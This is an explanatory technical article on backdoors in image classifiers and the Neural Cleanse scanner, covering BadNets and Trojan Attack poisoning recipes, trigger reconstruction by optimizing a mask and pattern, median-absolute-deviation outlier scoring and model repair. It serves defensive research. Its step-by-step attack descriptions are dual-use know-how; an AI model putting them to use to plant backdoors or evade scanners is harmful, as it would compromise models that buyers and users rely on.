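# Neural Cleanse and its successors: finding backdoors in image classifiers by optimizing a mask and pattern and scoring outliers

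## Backdoored image classifiers and the defender's task

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a type of traffic sign or a person's name. Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a collection of example images. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in those weights. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary images normally, but it gives an image with a particular mark, called the trigger, a label that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target label.

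*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed one of the first general methods for finding such backdoors in a finished model. The method tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to clean images. The reasoning is that a planted trigger is a shortcut and needs few pixels, so a label with an unusually small patch is suspect. Researchers have since changed what the search looks for, and have built versions that need no access to the model's internals or no clean images. Programs that take a model and classify it as clean or backdoored are called scanners. How well they work depends heavily on how the attacker built the backdoor.

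### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Training a large network can take weeks on many processors. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out in *BadNets* that many users therefore pay a cloud service to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it to their own task. Either way, someone else has had control of the weights, which gives an attacker the opportunity to insert a backdoor. The user can still measure accuracy on held-out images and reject a model that scores badly, so the attacker has to keep accuracy on clean images high while making the model mislabel images with the trigger.

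Gu and colleagues met both by poisoning the training data. Wang and colleagues later followed their recipe on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They picked a target label at random, pasted a white square of 4 × 4 pixels into the bottom right corner of some of the 32 × 32 pixel training images, and changed the labels of those images to the target label. In this and three similar tasks, they altered 10 to 20% of the training data, adjusting the share to get a high success rate with little loss of accuracy. They then trained the network in the ordinary way. This is enough to create the backdoor because training reinforces whatever predicts the labels, and in the altered data the white square always predicts the target label.

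The usual measure of a backdoor's effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. On GTSRB, it was 97.40%. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for the same network trained on unaltered data. A user who buys the model would not notice this difference of about a third of a percentage point because they have no clean version to compare it with.

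In the original BadNets experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough to trigger the backdoor. Gu and colleagues ran 90 attacks, one for every way of turning one digit into another, and each failed on at most 0.09% of the triggered images. They also built an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger turns each digit into the next one up, so that every label is a target. It worked on over 99% of triggered images.

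Gu and colleagues' road-sign test used American signs and a detector that first locates a sign and then classifies it. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and each made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. A real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near the researchers' office had the same effect. Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor. When they retrained the last layers of a backdoored American network on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. For a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, accuracy was only 2.5 points lower on images with the trigger than on clean ones.

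BadNets requires control over the training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, did without it. In their Trojan Attack, the attacker downloads a finished model, modifies it within minutes or hours, and publishes it again. The steps run roughly as follows:

1. The attacker fixes the outline and position of the trigger, for instance the shape of a logo, and picks an internal neuron with strong connections to the layer before it.
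2. An optimization adjusts the colours inside the outline until that neuron responds strongly. In one illustration its value rises from 0.1 to 10.
3. Since the real training images are missing, the attacker synthesizes a stand-in for each label, by altering a starting image until the network assigns it that label with high confidence.
4. The attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on these stand-ins, with and without the trigger, so that the neuron now leads to the target label.

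Liu and colleagues had tried arbitrary logos and found that they worked poorly, because each logo affects many neurons only slightly. The main difference between the two attacks is that a BadNets attacker chooses any mark and trains the network to detect it, while the Trojan Attack computes a mark to suit features the network already has. Wang and colleagues tested two face-recognition models from the Trojan Attack whose triggers cover 7% of the image, compared with roughly 1% for their own white squares.

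The same few image datasets appear throughout the literature on scanners. The table lists their class counts and the attack success rates of the backdoored models on which Wang and colleagues tested their method.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale | 10 | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | not used |
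| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 97.40% |
| PubFig | Faces of public figures | 65 | 97.03% |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | not used |
| YouTube Face | Faces from YouTube videos | 1,283 | 97.20% |
| VGG Face | Faces (the two Trojan Attack models) | 2,622 | 99.9% and 97.6% |

The number of classes matters more here than in most work on image recognition, because Neural Cleanse runs one search per label and then compares the labels. It has ten values to compare on MNIST and 1,283 on YouTube Face. Among the four models with white-square triggers, clean accuracy fell most on PubFig, by 2.62 percentage points. PubFig has only 5,850 training images, and Wang and colleagues built its model by adapting the last four layers of a larger face-recognition network.

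### What the defender has and must find out

The defender in *Neural Cleanse* has a trained model that may or may not contain a backdoor, a set of correctly labelled clean images, and computing power to run and modify the network. The defender also has the model's weights, and can use them to calculate how any change to an input would shift the output. This is called white-box access. With black-box access, a defender can only submit images and read the answers. The defender does not have the attacker's training data, in which the altered images might stand out, and does not know the trigger or target label of any backdoor.

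Wang and colleagues made the defender's task slightly easier in their published experiments by running the search on training images, which a real defender may not have. They report that test images gave similar results.

The setting is realistic for organizations that take models from vendors or public repositories. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, worked in the same setting in TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors that it started in 2020. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training because buyers can often see little or nothing of the data and the training process.

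Simpler checks are of limited use to the defender. Measuring accuracy does not expose a backdoor, which is designed to stay inactive on test images without triggers. Screening images for triggers is hard because a trigger can have any shape and occupy only a few pixels in a corner. Liu and colleagues had suggested examining the model's ordinary mistakes, which might lean towards the target label. Wang and colleagues tried this, but it consistently failed on their backdoored GTSRB model.

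There are three things to find out:

- Does the model contain a backdoor?
- If so, which label does it target?
- What does the trigger look like?

Detecting a backdoor, identifying its target label and reconstructing its trigger are separate tasks, and a scanner can succeed at one and fail at another. It can correctly flag a model as backdoored but identify the wrong label, or identify the right label but produce a patch that looks little like the attacker's. TrojAI's detection rounds required competitors only to determine whether a model contained a backdoor, and some of their detectors examined only weight statistics and did not try to find a trigger. Wang and colleagues wanted to do all three, partly because they planned to use the reconstructed trigger to filter out malicious inputs and repair the model.

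Neural Cleanse also assumes that most labels in a backdoored model are not backdoor targets, on the grounds that an attacker who wants to avoid detection will not plant many backdoors at once. An all-to-all attack violates this assumption because it makes every label a target.

### Trigger-like changes in clean models

Clean networks are also easy to fool, which further complicates the defender's task. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image, found by maximizing the network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that several kinds of model consistently make such mistakes, with high confidence. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer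 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes it as a natural-looking input $\tilde{x}$, made from a real image $x$, for which the distance $\|x-\tilde{x}\|$ is very small and the network's output is wrong.

Wang and colleagues distinguished backdoors from adversarial examples in two ways. They correctly noted that a backdoor has to be put into the model, while an adversarial example requires no tampering with it. They also wrote that an adversarial change affects only the image it was made for, whereas a trigger works on arbitrary images. This is true only of image-specific adversarial changes, and researchers already knew of other kinds by 2019.

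Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern $v$, limited in size by a fixed bound, that changes the label a classifier $\hat{k}$ gives to most images, so that $\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)$ for most $x$. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the network on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the total back within the bound. They tested six networks trained on ImageNet and allowed no pixel value to change by more than 10, on images whose largest value averages about 250. The patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of images that the algorithm had not used. Unlike the triggers above, these patterns cover the whole image and target no particular label, although the fooled images tended to fall into a few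 dominant classes.

The adversarial patch comes closer. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be faint and confined it to one region. They optimized the contents of a patch $p$ to make a chosen class $\hat{y}$ as probable as possible on average:

$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t)\right)\right]$$

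Here $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as rotation or scaling, and the average runs over many images, locations and transformations. A printed sticker made this way changed the classification of a table-top scene from "banana", at 97% confidence, to "toaster", at 99%, in a network that nobody had tampered with.

This functions as a trigger because one patch makes the classifier assign many images the same target label. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that when a detector finds a patch that causes strong misclassification, the patch could be either a planted trigger or an adversarial example. They describe false positives as a major issue throughout TrojAI.

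Planted triggers and accidental weaknesses tend to differ in how large the patch must be and how reliably it works. Brown and colleagues noted that their patches had to be much larger than the changes needed to fool a network on a single image. The TrojAI evaluators measured the effect of size by optimizing patches against clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. Patches of 48 × 48 pixels in the background of a 256 × 256 image had consistently high success rates. At 16 × 16 pixels, the typical success rate fell below 20%, though some models remained easy to fool. Patches on the sign itself, at about the size of the programme's own triggers, did better than that on average, but still worse than the planted triggers, which the evaluators had engineered to work almost every time. The evaluators concluded that accidental weaknesses had not distorted their scoring. Their models had received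 varying amounts of adversarial training, so the gap could be narrower in a network without it.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the Internet for counterparts to 20 types of planted backdoor. Their framework found 315 of these "natural backdoors", of which existing scanners could detect at most 65. They argue that an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one. If so, flagging a clean model for such a weakness is a useful warning, but most tests would count it as a false alarm because they score a scanner on whether somebody planted a backdoor.

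A large enough patch will often send most images to one label even in a clean network, so a defender cannot conclude that a model is backdoored just because such a patch exists. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the smallest patch that works for each label with those for the other labels.

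## Searching for the smallest trigger for each label

### Why a backdoor needs only a small change

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as dividing the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. To make the model label an image of B as A, an attacker has to change the image enough to move it into A's region. A single change that works on every image usually has to be large, because it must move even the images furthest from that region. A backdoor creates a shortcut, because adding the trigger moves an image into the target label's region whatever else the image shows.

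Write $\delta_{i\to t}$ for the smallest change that moves every image of label $i$ to label $t$, and $|T_t|$ for the size of a trigger that targets $t$. The first of the paper's two observations is

$$\delta_{i\to t}\le |T_t|$$

This follows from the definitions. The trigger is itself a change that moves the images to $t$, and the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. If the trigger works on images of every label, the same bound holds for $\delta_{\forall\to t}$, the smallest change that moves all images to $t$. The second observation adds a comparison with the other labels:

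$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\le |T_t|\ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The comparison on the right is an assumption. Wang and colleagues expect an attacker to keep the trigger small to avoid notice, and they expect clean labels to need much larger changes. They did not prove this, and nobody could prove it for all models, because a natural backdoor of the kind Tao and colleagues found can violate it. The evidence for it comes from tests by Wang and colleagues on six backdoored models. In all six, the patch for the target label was much smaller than the smallest patch for any other label.

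Even the bound on the left holds only for a trigger that works on every image. The white square on GTSRB worked on 97.40% of test images, while the search requires 99%, so the attacker's own trigger might not meet that threshold. The bound also applies to the smallest change that exists, but an optimizer returns only the smallest one it finds. If the search gets stuck, it can return a patch larger than the trigger, and the defender may miss the backdoor.

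### The mask, the pattern and the loss

The search describes a possible trigger with two arrays of numbers. The pattern $\Delta$ holds colours, and the mask $m$ sets how far those colours overwrite the image. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and colour channel $c$, the altered image is

$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. Each pixel has one mask value, shared by its colour channels, and a separate pattern value for each channel. For a GTSRB image of 32 × 32 pixels, the search therefore adjusts 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values.

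The triggers in the earlier attacks were opaque, with mask values of only 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues allowed everything in between so that they could use gradients, which show how a small change in each number would alter the result. The quantity to minimize is

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,|m|\qquad\text{for }x\in X$$

Here $A$ is the blending operation above, $f$ is the model, $y_t$ is the label being tested and $X$ is the set of clean images. The first term, $\ell$, is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y_t$. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ favours smaller but less reliable patches. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

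The L1 norm measures area weighted by opacity. Two half-transparent pixels count as much as one opaque pixel, and the colours do not count. An opaque 4 × 4 pixel square has a norm of 16 even if its colours barely differ from those of the image underneath.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) that this optimization is formally a search for the smallest adversarial patch, and that it relies on an unstated assumption that such patches are large in models without a backdoor.

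### How the search runs

In Wang's *visualizer.py* (2018), the official code for the search, the optimizer does not adjust the mask directly. It adjusts a variable $w$ for each pixel, which can take any value, and computes the mask from it:

$$m=\frac{\tanh(w)}{2}+\frac{1}{2}$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so $m$ stays between 0 and 1 for any value of $w$. The pattern comes from the same formula multiplied by 255, the largest colour value. Without these limits, an optimization step could produce a negative opacity or a colour value outside the valid range.

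Adam, a standard gradient method, updates the mask and pattern together. It moves each variable in the direction that reduces the loss and scales the move using running averages of recent gradients. Wang set the two averaging constants to 0.5 and 0.9, lower than the usual 0.9 and 0.999, so older gradients lose influence sooner. The code processes images in batches of 32, and a fixed number of batches makes up one step. After each step, it calculates the share of altered images that the model assigned to the label being tested.

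The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the model and the image size. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took a ratio of 1 to 1,000 between the two terms from the released code. At a $\lambda$ of 0.001, an opaque 4 × 4 square adds 0.016 to the loss, while a mask covering a whole PubFig image of 224 × 224 pixels adds about 50. The code therefore changes $\lambda$ as it goes:

1. At first, $\lambda$ is 0. The search only has to find a change that works, and the change may cover the entire image.
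2. When the success rate has been at least 99% for 10 steps in a row, the code sets $\lambda$ to its starting value.
3. After every further 10 consecutive steps at 99% or more, it multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.5, which puts more pressure on the size of the mask.
4. After 10 consecutive steps below 99%, it divides $\lambda$ by $1.5^{1.5}$, or about 1.84.

In a comment in the file, Wang gives the divisor as the square root of the multiplier, which would be about 1.22. A reimplementation based on the comment will lower $\lambda$ more slowly after it has become too large.

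The code keeps a copy of the smallest mask that has reached 99%. The search stops once this mask has shrunk by no more than 1% in each of 20 consecutive steps and $\lambda$ has gone both up and down. The second condition prevents the search from stopping before $\lambda$ has been high enough to make the patch fail. If the search never meets both conditions, it stops after a fixed number of steps. If no mask reached 99%, the code returns the last one it had, so a label without a working patch still contributes a size to the comparison.

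Wang and colleagues report that changing the 99% threshold had little effect on detection. In the official file, the user must set the starting $\lambda$, the step limit and the learning rate, which scales Adam's updates. A port in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (*art.defences.transformer.poisoning*) supplies values for all three.

| Setting | Wang | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
|---|---|---|
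| Required success rate | 99% | 99% |
| Consecutive steps before λ changes | 10 | 5 |
| Steps without progress before stopping | 20 | 10 |
| Factor that raises λ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Images per batch | 32 | 32 |
| Norm of the mask | L1 | L2 |
| Starting λ | set by the user | 0.001 |
| Maximum steps | set by the user | 1,000 |
| Learning rate | set by the user | 0.1 |

The difference in norm affects which masks the search favours. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared values, gives one opaque pixel a size of 1 and two half-transparent pixels a size of about 0.71, so it favours faint, spread-out masks. The L1 norm gives both a size of 1. Someone who runs the port with its defaults is therefore minimizing a different quantity from the one in the 2019 paper.

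### A four-pixel example

Take an image of four greyscale pixels, all black, and let black be 0 and white be 1. An attacker has planted a backdoor for label A whose trigger is a white fourth pixel. Suppose that the network's score for A exceeds its score for the correct label by

$$z=10x_4-5$$

and that the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, ignoring all other labels. The black image gives $z=-5$ and a probability of 0.7%. With the trigger, $z$ is 5 and the probability is 99.3%.

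To keep the arithmetic short, fix the pattern at white and let $m$ be the mask value on the fourth pixel. The other three pixels have no influence on A, so any positive $\lambda$ drives their mask values towards 0. The fourth pixel of the altered image is then equal to $m$, and the loss is

$$\ln\left(1+e^{5-10m}\right)+\lambda m$$

The optimizer starts at $m=0.5$ with $\lambda=0$. The loss is 0.69 and falls as $m$ grows, so the optimizer raises $m$ towards 1, where the loss is 0.007. The success rate is now 100%, and after 10 steps $\lambda$ takes its starting value, 0.1 in this example. The loss is now lowest where the gradients of its two terms with respect to $m$ cancel, which happens at $m=0.96$, where the probability of A is 99%.

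The network still outputs A, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. If the optimizer has time to settle after each change, $\lambda$ is about 3.8 and the best $m$ is 0.55 after nine rises. The tenth rise takes $\lambda$ to about 5.8 and the best $m$ to 0.47, which makes $z$ negative, and the network returns to the correct label. After 10 failed steps, the code cuts $\lambda$ to about 3.1 and the patch works again. The smallest working mask it has stored is just above 0.5.

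Now run the search for a clean label B, whose score exceeds that of the correct label by

$$z=2.5(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)-5$$

Every pixel contributes a little toward B, and the network outputs B only when the mask values add up to more than 2. The search therefore returns a mask size of about 0.5 for A and about 2 for B.

The attacker's trigger has size 1, so the result for A is within the bound in the first observation. It is half the size of the trigger because a grey pixel is enough to activate the backdoor. The larger result for B, however, depends entirely on the numbers chosen for it. If B's score had depended on one pixel with a weight of 10, the result for B would also have been 0.5, even though B has no backdoor.

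### How closely the recovered triggers match

Wang and colleagues compared the attackers' triggers with the recovered ones, which are the masks and patterns that the search returned for the target labels. The table gives the L1 norms for their six models. The last column gives the overlap between the neurons that each trigger activates, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical sets).

| Model | Original trigger | Recovered trigger | Recovered as share of original | Neuron overlap |
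|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 75% | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 92% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 91% | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.1 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% | 0.12 |

The first four models have BadNets backdoors triggered by a white square. In each, the recovered trigger is in the same corner as the original and looks roughly like it. However, some pixels are missing on MNIST and PubFig, and many pixels are not white in the models that take colour images. The recovered PubFig trigger's norm is less than a third of the original's, though Wang and colleagues call the trigger slightly smaller.

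In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered triggers appear in a different part of the image and look nothing like the originals. The recovered square is at least ten times smaller than the original, as Wang and colleagues say of both triggers, but the recovered watermark is only about six times smaller.

The recovered triggers all have success rates above 97.5%, compared with above 97.0% for the originals. The search selects for success, so these high rates are expected and are only weak evidence that the defender has found the attacker's trigger.

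Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the shrinkage. A network trained on a white square may not have learned its exact shape and colour, so a slightly different patch can activate the backdoor more effectively. The penalty on size also removes any pixel that the backdoor does not need. A third possibility, as in the four-pixel example, is that the pixels remain but become partly transparent. The norm alone cannot distinguish these cases, because a value of 12 could come from 12 opaque pixels or from 16 pixels at 75% opacity.

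Neural Cleanse attributes the much greater shrinkage of the recovered triggers in the Trojan Attack models to the attack's side effects on neurons it does not target. These side effects let many different patches activate the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest it can find.

Two patches can look different and still have the same effect inside the network, so Wang and colleagues also compared neuron activations. They used the second-to-last layer, where the network has condensed the image into a set of features. For each model, they ranked the neurons by how much their activation rose when they added the trigger to clean images, and took the top 1%. This is about five neurons for MNIST and GTSRB, where the layer has 512. The attack still worked when they set all the others to zero, so these few neurons are enough for the backdoor.

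They then fed each network 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images with a trigger. On GTSRB, the average activation of the backdoor neurons was 43 for clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the original. In the other BadNets models, the recovered trigger produced between 74% and 89% of the original's activation. In the Trojan Attack models, it produced only about half, but still several times the level for clean images.

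Wang and colleagues concluded from these figures that both triggers activate the same backdoor neurons. But a recovered trigger could raise the activation of those neurons while relying mainly on others. To test this, they identified the top 1% of neurons separately for each trigger in an appendix, then divided the number in both sets by the number in either set. The ratios, in the table's last column, support the conclusion for the BadNets models, although less strongly for YouTube Face. In the Trojan Attack models, the two triggers share few of their most important neurons, so the recovered trigger activates the backdoor in a different way.

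### The cost of searching every label

The search takes an average of 14.6 seconds per label on the YouTube Face model, so a full scan of its 1,283 labels takes 5.2 hours on one Nvidia Titan X graphics processor. For the larger Trojan Attack models, which have 2,622 labels, Wang and colleagues say a full scan takes up to 17 days, or more than nine minutes per label.

Neural Cleanse can reduce computation by stopping most of the searches early. The optimizer usually finds a rough solution within a few iterations and spends the rest of its time refining it. After each iteration, the faster method lists the 100 labels with the smallest masks. It ends this first stage when consecutive lists have had more than 50 labels in common for 10 iterations. It then runs the full search on those 100 labels, and on another 100 chosen at random to show how large the masks for ordinary labels are.

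On YouTube Face, the first stage took 35 minutes and the second 44, or about 1.3 hours in total, which is 75% less than the full scan. The target label was among the 100 labels kept for the second stage. Its anomaly index, the outlier score that Neural Cleanse computes from the trigger sizes, was almost unchanged at 3.92, compared with 3.91 in the full scan. The shortened method wrongly flagged 9 clean labels, compared with 23 for the full scan. Wang and colleagues used the shortened method for their results on both Trojan Attack models.

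Dropping labels after a short first stage is safe only if the target label already has one of the smaller masks by then. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that it often does not. They worked with models from the TrojAI programme, which allowed 600 seconds per model in its second round. For a backdoored model with 14 labels, they ran 10 steps of the search on each label and kept the five with the smallest masks. The target label's mask was still larger than most of the others, so the scan dropped that label.

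They also examined 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. After a short warm-up on every label, the target label had the smallest mask in only 60 to 70% of the models, and this share rose to about 90% after much longer optimization. The shortened scan does not need the target label to rank first, because a label in second or third place would still be kept. Their own scanner, K-Arm, does not permanently discard labels. It repeatedly chooses which label to optimize next, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, and makes some choices at random so that a label with a slow start can return.

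Early selection classified an average of 58% of the TrojAI models correctly as clean or backdoored. Shen and colleagues present this as evidence against early selection, but the full search did little better where they could run both. On the first-round models, which have five labels, the full search was correct for 72% and early selection for 71%. On 14 ImageNet models, half of which had Trojan Attack backdoors, the full search was correct for 71% and early selection for 64%, a difference of one model. Most of the errors in these two comparisons must therefore have causes other than dropped labels. The full search took more than 55 hours for each ImageNet model.

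### Removing the backdoor with the recovered trigger

Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects an image if it too strongly activates the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of images with the original trigger in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models.

Neural Cleanse also tested disabling the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. On GTSRB, disabling about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and reduced accuracy on clean images by 5.06 percentage points. Disabling only the top 1% was not enough, because lower-ranked neurons could still activate the backdoor. The method failed on Trojan Square, where the recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1% but the original trigger's was still 87.3%.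 A defender can measure only the recovered trigger, and so would have believed that the repair had largely worked.

Retraining was more successful. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training images, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of them and left all the labels correct. They then trained the model on this set for a single pass to teach it to ignore the trigger, a method they call unlearning. For PubFig, which has few images, they used the entire training set.

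| Model | Before | Retrained with recovered trigger | Retrained with original trigger | Retrained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

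The table shows the success rate of the attacker's original trigger. Unlearning with the recovered trigger reduced that rate to 6.70% or less in every model. Accuracy on clean images rose in four of the six models, and the largest drop was 3.6 percentage points, on GTSRB.

Retraining on clean images alone left the backdoor almost intact in the BadNets models, so the recovered trigger was essential to removing it. In the Trojan Attack models, the same retraining removed most or all of the backdoor, so the low success rates there are weak evidence that the search had found the trigger the attacker planted.

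## Flagging labels by median absolute deviation

The search returns one recovered trigger per label, and the defender must then decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse compares each trigger's norm with the others from the same model. A fixed limit would not work across models, because the recovered trigger for the target label had a norm of 14.7 on GTSRB and 311.2 in Trojan Square. The method's outlier test comes from robust statistics, which deals with estimates that a few extreme values cannot distort.

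### The anomaly index

The median of a set of numbers is the middle one when they are in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if their count is even. Let $s_i$ be the L1 norm of the mask for label $i$, and let $M$ be the median of these norms. The median absolute deviation is the median distance from $M$:

$$\text{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\,|s_i-M|$$

Half of the norms lie within one MAD of the median. In a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, half of the values lie within some distance $q\sigma$ of the centre. A quarter then lie above that range and a quarter below, so $q$ is the point with three quarters of the standard normal distribution to its left, which is 0.6745. The MAD of normally distributed values is therefore $0.6745\,\sigma$, and

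$$\sigma=\frac{\text{MAD}}{0.6745}=1.4826\,\text{MAD}$$

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 thus puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. The anomaly index of a label is its distance from the median on that scale:

$$a_i=\frac{|s_i-M|}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}}$$

Neural Cleanse flags a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. It ignores labels with unusually large norms, since a label being hard to reach is not evidence of a backdoor. It considers the whole model backdoored if the label with the smallest norm has an index above 2. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) still gives the threshold as 2.

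The official code comes with a backdoored GTSRB model as an example. The median norm over its 43 labels is 64.47, and the MAD, already multiplied by 1.4826, is 13.24. Label 33 has the smallest norm, 16.12, so its index is

$$\frac{64.47-16.12}{13.24}=3.65$$

The cut-off for this model is $64.47-2\times13.24$, or about 38. Only label 33 is below the cut-off, and the code correctly reports it as the target.

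A reimplementation that omits the constant produces indices 1.48 times as large. A threshold of 2 then corresponds to only 1.35 on the scaled index, and about 9% of normally distributed norms fall below the cut-off instead of 2.3%. Published thresholds are therefore comparable only if they use the same scaling. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) divides by the plain MAD and sets its threshold at 7, which is about 4.7 on the scaled index. It also compares pairs of classes and uses a different measure of trigger size, so the right threshold could differ for those reasons too.

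### Why not the mean and standard deviation?

The more familiar test would count how many standard deviations a norm lies below the mean, but outliers change both the mean and the standard deviation. For example, ten labels might have norms of 12, 50, 54, 57, 59, 61, 63, 66, 70 and 74, where the label at 12 is the target. The largest norm could be 300 instead of 74 if the search found no working patch for that label and returned a mask that covers much of the image.

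| Quantity | Largest norm 74 | Largest norm 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 56.6 | 79.2 |
| Standard deviation | 17.2 | 79.2 |
| Target's distance below the mean, in standard deviations | 2.59 | 0.85 |
| Median | 60 | 60 |
| MAD × 1.4826 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Target's anomaly index | 5.40 | 5.40 |

One hard-to-reach label is enough to hide the target from the test based on the standard deviation. The anomaly index does not change, because the median and the MAD do not depend on how far away the most extreme value is.

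The target's own small norm also inflates the standard deviation. No value in a set of $n$ can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations from the mean. For ten labels this limit is 2.85. For five labels, as in the first TrojAI round, it is 1.79, so a threshold of 2 could never flag any label.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the largest share of values that can be arbitrarily wrong without making the estimate arbitrarily wrong. It is 0 for the mean and approaches one half for the median as the number of values grows (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019, *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*). The MAD has the same breakdown point as the median. For ten values it is 0.4, so four of the ten norms could be wrong by any amount without making either estimate arbitrarily wrong.

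The median absolute deviation resists outliers only when most values are ordinary. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics, Part 1*, defines an outlier as an observation that deviates from the fit suggested by the majority. Neural Cleanse therefore needs most labels to be clean.

### What an index above 2 means

Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 is an outlier with more than 95% probability. The figure comes from the normal distribution, in which 95.4% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. It measures how often an ordinary value stays within those limits, not how likely a value outside them is to be abnormal, which also depends on how many ordinary and abnormal values there are. Wang and colleagues also write that a model with an index above 3 is infected with more than 99.7% probability. This claim has the same problem, and it applies a figure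 for a single label to a model with many labels.

Some arithmetic shows how much the number of labels matters. Suppose that the norms of clean labels are independent and normally distributed, and that the median and MAD are accurate. Only the lower tail counts, so a clean label has a 2.3% chance of an index above 2 on the side that Neural Cleanse flags. The chance of at least one false flag among $N$ clean labels is

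$$1-0.977^N$$

The table gives results for completely clean models, calculated under this assumption rather than measured. The last column shows the threshold needed to keep the chance of any false flag at 5%.

| Labels | Dataset | Expected false flags | Chance of at least one | Threshold for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MNIST | 0.23 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | GTSRB | 0.98 | 63% | 3.04 |
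| 65 | PubFig | 1.5 | 78% | 3.16 |
| 1,283 | YouTube Face | 29 | almost 100% | 3.94 |
| 2,622 | VGG Face | 60 | almost 100% | 4.11 |

Under the same assumption, the 42 clean labels in a GTSRB model with one target label produce 0.96 false flags on average. Even if the scanner always flags the target, a flagged label is therefore the target only about half the time, rather than 95% of the time. The proportion is lower still if many of the scanned models are clean.

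The figures in the table are probably too low for models with few labels. The MAD tends to underestimate the spread in small samples, and dividing by too small a spread makes every index too large. A formula that Park and colleagues fitted to simulations gives a shortfall of roughly 8% for ten values. With 43 labels the shortfall is only about 2%.

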